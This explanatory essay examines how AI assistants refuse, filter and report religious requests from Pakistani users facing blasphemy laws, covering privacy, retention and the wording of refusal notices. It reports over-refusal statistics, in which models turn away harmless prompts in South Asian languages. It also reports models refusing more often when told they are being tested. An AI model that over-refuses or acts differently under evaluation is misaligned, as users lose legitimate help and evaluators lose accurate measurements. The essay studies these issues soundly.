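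Posts about religion were 1.49 times as common among the refusals as in the full set. Only nationality had a higher ratio. Swear words mattered less than a post's overall toxicity. In the set of posts with the most refusals, only about 20% of the refused posts contained swear words. The models seem to have reacted to the mention of a group together with hostility towards it, and a defence brief in a blasphemy case contains both.

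### Differences between languages

A rule that works in English may fail in Urdu. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) gave ten models 500 prompts in each of twelve South Asian languages, including Urdu and Punjabi. The models refused 4% to 9% of the harmless prompts, which included questions as simple as what the capital of an Indian state is. A small Mistral model did worst, refusing 61.6% of harmless prompts in Punjabi, the most common mother tongue in Pakistan.

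Over 60% of the answers to political and religious prompts were refusals or unsafe. That figure does not measure over-refusal, because the researchers wrote most of those prompts to be provocative. A prompt got the same safety label in all twelve languages only 12.8% of the time, but requiring all twelve to match is a demanding standard. If each translation independently had an 85% chance of getting the expected label, all twelve would get it only about 14% of the time.

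Models can also fail to refuse requests they should refuse. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) tested four small open-weight models on 100 harmful requests. They refused 83% to 100% in English but only 5% to 60% in Somali. Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate fell from 100% in English to 7% in Somali. If the filter in the base-rate example caught 7% of insults in some language instead of 95%, it would stop 70 of them and might still turn away 199,980 other users.

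Urdu has far more speakers and more text online than Somali, so the drop would probably be smaller. But Pakistanis also write Urdu in Latin letters, and they write Punjabi in a different script from the one used in India. A provider that tests only formal Urdu would miss much of what its users type.

Telling a model that it is being tested can also change the result. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (Garg, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) tested four open-weight models in English and five Indian languages, but not Urdu. In the Indian languages, the models refused 6.9% of harmless requests normally and 11.3% when told in a note that they were in a safety test. In English, the note raised refusals of harmless requests by only 1.1 percentage points. The models also refused harmful requests more often with the note in every language. A provider that tells its model about the test will therefore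 overestimate both how many insults the rule stops and how many harmless requests it blocks.

### Testing the rule before launch

A small test can miss a large number of errors. If a provider tries 200 legitimate requests and the assistant answers all of them, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.5%, by a rule of thumb that divides three by the number of trials to get a limit with 95% confidence. In the example above, that would be about 150,000 wrong refusals. To rule out an error rate above 0.1%, the provider needs about 3,000 legitimate requests with no wrong refusals, and it needs that many in each language it wants to make a claim about.

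The test should consist mostly of hard legitimate requests like those in the first table, because even a bad filter would allow questions about prayer times. The provider should pair each request about Muhammad with a matching one about Jesus or the Buddha, to tell whether the rule or the model's existing behavior caused a refusal. Pakistani historians, lawyers, Christians and Ahmadis should write many of the requests, since an engineer in California is unlikely to know what a prayer notice normally contains.

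The provider also has to count weakened answers as refusals. The Oversight Board classed a satirical poem as a refusal if it contained no criticism of its target. By that standard, a summary of a critical biography that leaves out the criticism is a refusal, even if the assistant never says it can't help. A provider that searches its logs only for apologies would record the summary as a success.

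A single test is not enough, because companies keep changing their models. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* describes AI Watchman, which tracks refusals on more than 400 social issues over time. A provider should likewise repeat its own test whenever it changes the model, the filter or the instructions.

### One policy for every country

A provider can reasonably make the editorial choice that its assistant won't write gratuitous insults about anyone's religion, whether the user is in Lahore or Toronto. People who want to mock Muhammad can still write their own material, and a company has no general duty to write it for them.

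Under a worldwide policy, the provider doesn't need to know where users are, so location errors no longer matter. The provider also makes no claim about what Pakistani law prohibits, and the student in Lahore gets the same summary as a student in Toronto. If the policy covers only the last request in the first table, it doesn't affect the other nine.

Existing policies do not quite do this. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) states that no idea is inherently off limits for discussion, provided the model isn't causing significant harm. The October 2025 Spec forbids hateful content that targets people because of their religion, with an exception for critical or educational discussion. An insult to Muslims clearly breaks that rule, but a poem that ridicules Muhammad without demeaning his followers may not. The Spec also requires the assistant to avoid gratuitous abuse of individuals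 by default, but a user can switch this default off by explicitly requesting such abuse, as long as the result breaks no other rule. A provider that wanted to decline the poem everywhere would need another rule.

The provider would then have to decide which figures the rule protects. If the list contains only Muhammad, the provider has applied a version of Pakistan's law to the entire world. If it contains everyone whom a religious community reveres, it includes Mirza Ghulam Ahmad, the founder of the Ahmadi movement. Muslims applying for a Pakistani passport have long had to sign a declaration that he was an impostor, so the assistant might refuse to help write an insult that the state requires.

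A rule applied worldwide also causes wrongful refusals worldwide. Suppose the assistant receives a billion religious requests from all countries (another invented figure) and uses the filter from the original example. It would wrongly refuse about 20 million of them. The revised insult rule would probably have an error rate well below 2%, but its mistakes would now also affect historians and novelists in countries that have no blasphemy law.

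The policy also would not satisfy a strict reading of Section 295-C, which covers insinuation too, or a regulator who wanted the critical biography removed. The provider could truthfully say that it declines abusive requests everywhere, which might be enough to avoid a dispute, but it would still need to decide how to answer an order to refuse more than that.

Most companies would also have to write more clearly than they do now. The Future of Free Speech checked hate speech policies against four questions from a UN expert on free expression: whom the policy protects, what harm justifies it, what kinds of speech it covers, and which users are exempt. Of the seven companies with such a policy, only Mistral AI said precisely which groups it protected. None gave a clear reason for the restriction or exempted specific users, such as journalists. Google allowed educational and artistic exceptions,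 but the researchers found the wording too vague to count.

A worldwide policy can also be, in effect, a national restriction. If a company had no objection to mocking religious figures until a Pakistani official complained, it adopted the rule in response to the Pakistani state, even if the rule also applies in Toronto. Outsiders can check part of this by asking the assistant for equally harsh poems about Muhammad, Jesus and Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism. If it refuses only the poem about Muhammad, the company should stop describing the rule as a general policy against religious abuse.

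## Checking whether the restriction exposes the user

Even a narrow rule can endanger an innocent user, because the conversation records what the user asked and how the assistant responded. As of early December 2026, there appear to be no reports of a Pakistani blasphemy case based on a chatbot conversation. The known online cases concern social media. *Social Media Blasphemy Earns Death Sentence In Pakistan* (Zulqernain, 2026) reports one death sentence that came eight years after the case began. But in 2026 the NCCIA, which also investigates online blasphemy, tracked down three teenagers over what they had typed to an AI assistant.

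### How a conversation leaves the account

Suppose the student in Lahore asks for the summary of the critical biography. Whether the assistant answers or refuses, the exchange could reach a hostile person in several ways:

| Route | What the other person gets | What the provider controls |
|---|---|---|
| Shared phone | The whole history, if a cousin or classmate opens the app | Whether the app saves history or asks for a passcode |
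| Screenshot | One exchange, perhaps without its context | The words on the screen |
| Saved history on another device | The whole history, if the student forgot to log out of a college computer | Automatic log-out |
| Seized device | Everything on the phone, including accounts that are still open | How much history the app shows |
| Legal request | A name, an email address, perhaps the conversation | How it responds, and how long it keeps data |
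| Provider's own report | Whatever the provider sends | All of it |

Only the last two routes involve the provider's staff. A classmate can read the chat history in a few seconds on an unlocked phone, and police who have the phone can read it without asking the company. The wording of a refusal and the app's history settings therefore probably matter more to the student than the provider's policy on government requests.

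A firm that runs a homework app may keep its own logs of a student's conversations. If the firm is in Lahore, police can go to its office and ask for them. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* limits the company's July 2026 changes to consumer accounts, so a student using the app has to check the firm's own policy.

### Bahawalpur, Karachi and Lahore

All three teenagers were 17-year-old students who had used Claude, Anthropic's assistant. The police suspected violence in each case, and none of the reports mentions religious speech.

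| | Bahawalpur | Karachi | Lahore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Conversation on 12 September, arrest by 23 September | Conversations from 1 to 4 September | Arrest by 23 November |
| What he reportedly typed | A question about why his father was unharmed after swallowing methanol, and others about a plant toxin | A plan to kill a police officer's son | Questions about making explosives at home |
| Reported route to the NCCIA | Anthropic, the FBI, Pakistan's foreign ministry | Anthropic, the FBI | Anthropic and the FBI, or Anthropic alone |
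| What a search found | A phone and several chemicals, including methanol | No search reported | No chemicals, weapons or explosives |
| His explanation | Denied any plan | Said he was writing a story | None reported |
| Latest reported position | On bail | Under watch, no prosecution | Under investigation |

Geo News' *Chatbot that called FBI* (2026) has the fullest account of the Bahawalpur and Karachi cases. Investigators believe the Bahawalpur youth had put methanol in his father's food and wanted to know why it hadn't worked. When Claude refused to help further, he reportedly turned to Grok and ChatGPT, but only Anthropic alerted the FBI. His father supported him throughout, and a court granted him bail after his father forgave him.

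The police needed very little information to find the teenager. According to the FIR, as described in The Jerusalem Post's *Teenager in Pakistan arrested after allegedly using AI for poison guidance*, the foreign ministry passed on information from the FBI on 22 September that included an email address and several IP addresses. The NCCIA checked his identity against the national registration database and announced the arrest the next day. Its announcement mentioned only intelligence from abroad, according to Geo News' *Teenage arrested in Bahawalpur over AI-assisted attempt to poison father* (2026).

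The FIR lists the chemicals as possible ingredients for poison, but an NCCIA director said the youth had wanted to make biodiesel and only later asked what methanol does to the body. Methanol, sodium hydroxide and potassium hydroxide are ordinary ingredients for biodiesel, so finding them in his home is weaker evidence of a plan to make poison than it might seem.

Accounts of the Lahore arrest differ more. IANS's *17-year-old arrested in Lahore after Claude AI chat reveals blast plans* (2026), which relays another outlet's story, reports that the FBI and Anthropic informed Pakistan, that the target was a government college and that officers arrested the youth at home on Bedian Road. Mahmood's account of the NCCIA's news conference attributes the complaint to Claude itself (the officer presumably meant the company), describes the target as "a building", places the arrest in the DHA housing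 area and does not mention the FBI.

If every report passes through the FBI, someone in a country where blasphemy is lawful speech can decide not to forward a blasphemy report. A company that reports directly to the NCCIA removes that check.

Such reports also occur outside Pakistan and involve assistants other than Claude. Daily Pakistan's *Man arrested for Planning Son’s Murder using ChatGPT* (2026) describes a man's arrest in Brazil after someone alerted the authorities to his ChatGPT conversations. There is a good argument for reporting such threats. According to Geo News, OpenAI flagged a Canadian user's conversations months before the user killed eight people, but the company did not tell the police.

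The Karachi case shows how a mistaken report might harm someone. If the youth was writing a story, the NCCIA questioned him and his father over fiction, and it is still watching him.

A report about violence could also expose a user's religious questions. In Lahore the NCCIA seized the youth's devices to examine his conversations, online activity and contacts. An officer who found a summary of a critical biography on a seized phone, or a refusal that mentioned blasphemy, would already work for an agency that can open a separate blasphemy case. There are no reports that this has happened.

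### What providers may tell the police

Anthropic's privacy policy allows it to report users on its own initiative. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, reproduces the clause in force since 8 July 2026. Anthropic may share personal data with the authorities when it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm, or to address "fraud or other illegal activity", among other purposes. The previous version already allowed disclosures to protect health and safety, so Anthropic could report suspected violence before the change.

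The clause does not specify which country's law makes an activity illegal, so read literally, it could cover an offence under Section 295-C. There is no evidence that Anthropic reads it this way, but a user in Lahore can't rule it out from the text. ConductAtlas' *Mandatory CSAM Reporting to Authorities* quotes a passage of the usage policy in which Anthropic explicitly promises to report child sexual abuse. The company could promise just as explicitly not to report blasphemy.

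Companies have separate rules for government requests for user data. Anthropic grants these requests only when they come through valid legal process, except in emergencies, and notifies the user unless it believes the law forbids this. These rules don't limit what the company may disclose voluntarily.

OpenAI (2026) has published more detail about foreign requests. If the NCCIA wanted the name of the student who asked for the summary, the request would go through these steps:

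1. The NCCIA submits a legal demand through OpenAI's online portal and identifies the account, the records and the period it wants.
2. OpenAI may disclose the data if the demand would bind a company in Pakistan and if disclosure is consistent with US law, human rights norms and OpenAI's own policies.
3. If OpenAI does not disclose on that basis, the NCCIA has to use a government-to-government channel, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty.
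4. OpenAI notifies the user before disclosing anything, unless the law forbids it or there are exceptional circumstances.

A request for user data over a book summary should fail at step 2, because Section 295-C is incompatible with the Covenant. The emergency exception protects the user less, because it lets OpenAI disclose data without legal process if the company believes this is necessary to prevent death or serious injury. Once a mob is looking for the student, an officer can truthfully write that a life is in danger and ask for the student's details. The police might then protect the student, arrest them, or both. A provider should try to contact the user before it gives anyone that information.

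#### Published figures

The totals that OpenAI and Anthropic publish for user data requests don't include a figure for Pakistan. OpenAI received 71 requests in the second half of 2024 and 309 in the second half of 2025. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 794 for the first half of 2026, about eleven times as many as in the second half of 2024. Anthropic received 22 in the second half of 2025, not counting requests to preserve data.

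| Company and period | Account details | Conversations | Emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July to December 2024 | 57 (disclosed in 43) | 13 (10) | 1 (1) |
| OpenAI, July to December 2025 | 224 (146) | 75 (62) | 10 (1) |
| OpenAI, January to June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic, July to December 2025 | 20 (7) | 2 (2) | 0 |

OpenAI disclosed information in response to only one of ten emergency requests in late 2025, which is mildly reassuring. A breakdown by country would be more useful, and Anthropic could probably produce one, since its *Law enforcement requests* asks each agency to give its country.

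These totals also leave out reports that a company makes on its own initiative, which is how the three Pakistani cases reportedly began. Anthropic (2026) publishes counts of the accounts it banned (11.4 million in the first half of 2026) and of its reports about child abuse, but not of the users it reported to the police over violence.

Anthropic also reversed 42,000 bans after 398,000 appeals, or about 11%. People who appeal are not typical of everyone the company bans, but the reversals show that it makes a fair number of enforcement mistakes. A company that wrongly reports a user to the police can't remove the report from police files the way it can restore a banned account.

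### How a refusal notice becomes evidence

Suppose the student types, "Summarise the main arguments of this biography of Muhammad for my history essay," and a filter blocks the answer. The provider could display either of these notices:

- "I can't help with this because it may be blasphemy under Section 295-C of the Pakistan Penal Code."
- "Part of this answer is unavailable. Our help page lists the reasons we leave material out."

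The notice that cites the law gives the student more information, but it also links an essay question to a capital crime. A classmate who takes a screenshot to the police no longer has to explain why the question is blasphemous, because an American technology company appears to have already decided that it is. The officer, who may be afraid to dismiss any complaint, has one more reason to register an FIR.

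A refusal by the filter establishes very little about the request. In the invented example of 10 million religious requests, almost 200,000 of the refusals were mistakes. If each of these cited Section 295-C, the provider would be suggesting to all those people, in writing, that they had committed a crime punishable by death.

The notice could also affect how a court sees the student's intent. People often reword a request when software misinterprets it, but if the student did so after a notice about blasphemy, a prosecutor could argue that the student knew the request was unlawful and persisted. Section 295-A requires a "deliberate and malicious intention", and the notice would help the prosecutor argue at least that the intention was deliberate.

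#### Forged notices

Anyone can fake a refusal by changing the words a web page displays in their own browser and taking a screenshot. An accuser could put an insulting question above a genuine notice or invent the entire conversation. Prisoners told the National Commission for Human Rights that investigators accepted screenshots without properly examining phones, so a forgery might go unchallenged for years.

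A suspect in a Pakistani investigation allegedly used ChatGPT to pose as a woman and her brother and convince a graduate that he could arrange an American visa, according to Geo News' *Laiba suicide case* (2026).

Accusers could also trick users into sending them a genuine notice. IANS's *Blasphemy business network actively trying to trap people into committing blasphemy* (2026) quotes a Pakistani Christian who said that some people stalk religious minorities online and try to trap them into saying something blasphemous. Such a person could suggest a question for an assistant and then ask for a screenshot of the reply. If the reply mentioned blasphemy, the screenshot would give the accuser material for an accusation against the user.

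A provider can make forgery harder by publishing a rule that its notices never name an offence. A defence lawyer could then show that a screenshot citing Section 295-C did not come from the product.

Before launch, the provider should show Pakistani defence lawyers screenshots of its refusals, without explanation, and ask how a complainant could use each one. It should test the Urdu versions separately. An English notice about "disrespectful" content sounds mild, but a translator might choose the word *gustakhi*, which means insolence and is also a common term for insulting the Prophet.

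### Honest notices that don't accuse the user

OpenAI promises to tell users what type of information is missing and why, which is a good rule in most countries. For a student in Lahore, following it could produce the line "Criticism of the Prophet Muhammad omitted because of Pakistani law." The line is honest, but an accuser could use it against the student. If the provider says nothing, the student may hand in a thin summary believing that it is complete.

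Several designs reduce this conflict, and a provider can combine most of them.

| Design | What it does for the student | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral notice, with the reasons published elsewhere | Shows that something is missing without naming an offence | The student has to guess which reason applies |
| No stored legal label | Leaves no record that calls the request blasphemous | Staff find it harder to investigate mistakes |
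| Short retention | Removes old conversations before anyone asks for them | Also removes evidence that might expose a forgery |
| No automatic report for speech offences | Closes the direct route from the company to the police | Does nothing about screenshots or seized phones |
| Full answer with a warning about sharing it | Gives the student the summary and some idea of the risk | The risky text exists, and the warning may look incriminating |

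A neutral notice protects people only if it appears for many reasons. If 900 of every 1,000 notices in Pakistan followed questions about religion, accusers would soon learn what the notice meant. The provider should use the same sentence whether it omits something for copyright, safety or legal reasons, and its help page should cover every country. If the student asks whether the blasphemy law is the reason, the assistant should not lie. It can reply that it doesn't give reasons for individual omissions in a conversation and point to the help page.

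OpenAI could use this design only if it changed its promise. An exception seems justified where the reason for a refusal could itself endanger the reader, as long as the company announces the exception publicly.

Staff can still count refusals by country and category without attaching the category to an account. They should keep refusals made for legal reasons out of the system that flags dangerous conversations. The policy that ConductAtlas reproduces lets Anthropic use conversations flagged for safety review to improve its models, even if the user has opted out of training. If a blasphemy filter triggered the same flag, the student's essay question would have less privacy than a calculus question.

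#### How long to keep conversations

Anthropic keeps data for five years if a user lets it train on their conversations. Even deleted Claude conversations "aren't gone for 30 days", according to the heading of an analysis by ConductAtlas (2026). OpenAI preserves data for up to 90 days when the authorities make a valid request, and can extend this by another 90 days.

Accusers sometimes wait months to complain, as the supplier in Gujranwala did about video clips that Abbas had shared almost six months earlier. By then, a provider that deleted conversations after 30 days would have had none to hand over, while one that kept them for five years would still have them. Storing the text separately from the account would make the student harder to identify.

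A provider that deletes its logs quickly can't later help show that a screenshot is false. In Pakistan, short retention still seems the better choice, because investigators appear to have made little effort to find evidence that helps the accused. The provider could also let users download a digitally signed copy of a conversation, which would prove that nobody had altered the text. A student could keep the copy somewhere safer than their phone.

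Providers should also limit the identity data they hold by keeping the result of a check and deleting the document. Anthropic may ask users to verify their age or identity, sometimes with a government document or a photograph. Age checks have a purpose, since ThePrint notes that the company's services are not meant for anyone under 18, and all three teenagers were 17. But if a provider still holds a copy of the student's identity card, a legal request can produce a name without anyone having to trace an IP address.

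#### What to leave out of a report

A ban on reporting speech offences should not protect a preacher who asks for a post urging followers to burn Ahmadi homes. The provider can report him for threatening violence. Any such report should include only the messages that show the threat. If a novelist's account contains one alarming message and two years of questions about early Islam, the police do not need to see the questions.

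### Whether refusing protects the user

A provider can defend a country-specific refusal while accepting that the blasphemy law is unjust. It might argue that a 17-year-old who asks for a provocative text about the Prophet may not realise that forwarding it to one group could lead to a death sentence or a mob attack. On this view, the company should refuse because it knows the danger and can't undo the harm, and because a user's death would be far worse than going without the text.

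Protecting the user is a better argument for refusing than deference to the state, and it is persuasive for some requests. If a teenager wants a poem mocking Muhammad to post under his own name, a warning may only make him more eager to post it. A provider can decline to write that poem under a worldwide policy, without mentioning Pakistani law.

In the biography case, the argument depends on what the student does after a refusal. The Bahawalpur youth reportedly told Claude that he had Grok, then used other chatbots. His purpose was very different, and one case proves little, but anyone can easily switch assistants. A student who switches may get the same summary without a warning, and the refusal will still be in the first assistant's history.

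This example uses invented numbers to make the comparison clearer. Suppose 10,000 students ask for such a summary, and two of them would face an accusation if the assistant answered without a warning. Half of the students who get a refusal find a similar text elsewhere and run the same risk. Notices that cite blasphemy law cause another 0.5 accusations, and neutral notices cause 0.1.

| Choice | Calculation | Accusations per 10,000 requests |
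|---|---|---|
| Full answer, no warning | | 2.0 |
| Refusal that cites blasphemy law | 1 + 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Refusal with a neutral notice | 1 + 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Full answer, with a warning that prevents 40% of accusations | 2 × 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Full answer, with a warning that prevents 10% of accusations | 2 × 0.9 | 1.8 |

If the warning works well, it is safer than a refusal that cites the law and nearly as safe as a neutral refusal. The neutral refusal then prevents 0.1 more accusations per 10,000 requests than the warning, so 100,000 students lose the summary for each extra accusation prevented. If the warning works badly, that number falls to about 14,000, which makes the case for refusing much stronger.

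Nobody appears to have published the real numbers. A provider that refuses in order to protect users should at least test whether Pakistani users notice and follow a warning, and ask them whether they want this protection. Most adults in Lahore know more about the danger of a blasphemy accusation than the provider's engineers do, and some will decide that the essay is worth the risk.

The warning has to pass the same screenshot test as a refusal. "This text may be blasphemous in Pakistan" would fail because it attaches the damaging label to a complete answer instead of a refusal. A safer warning is "Before you save or share an answer about religion or politics, think about who might see it." The app can show this warning outside the conversation, leave it out of the saved history and offer a temporary chat beside it.
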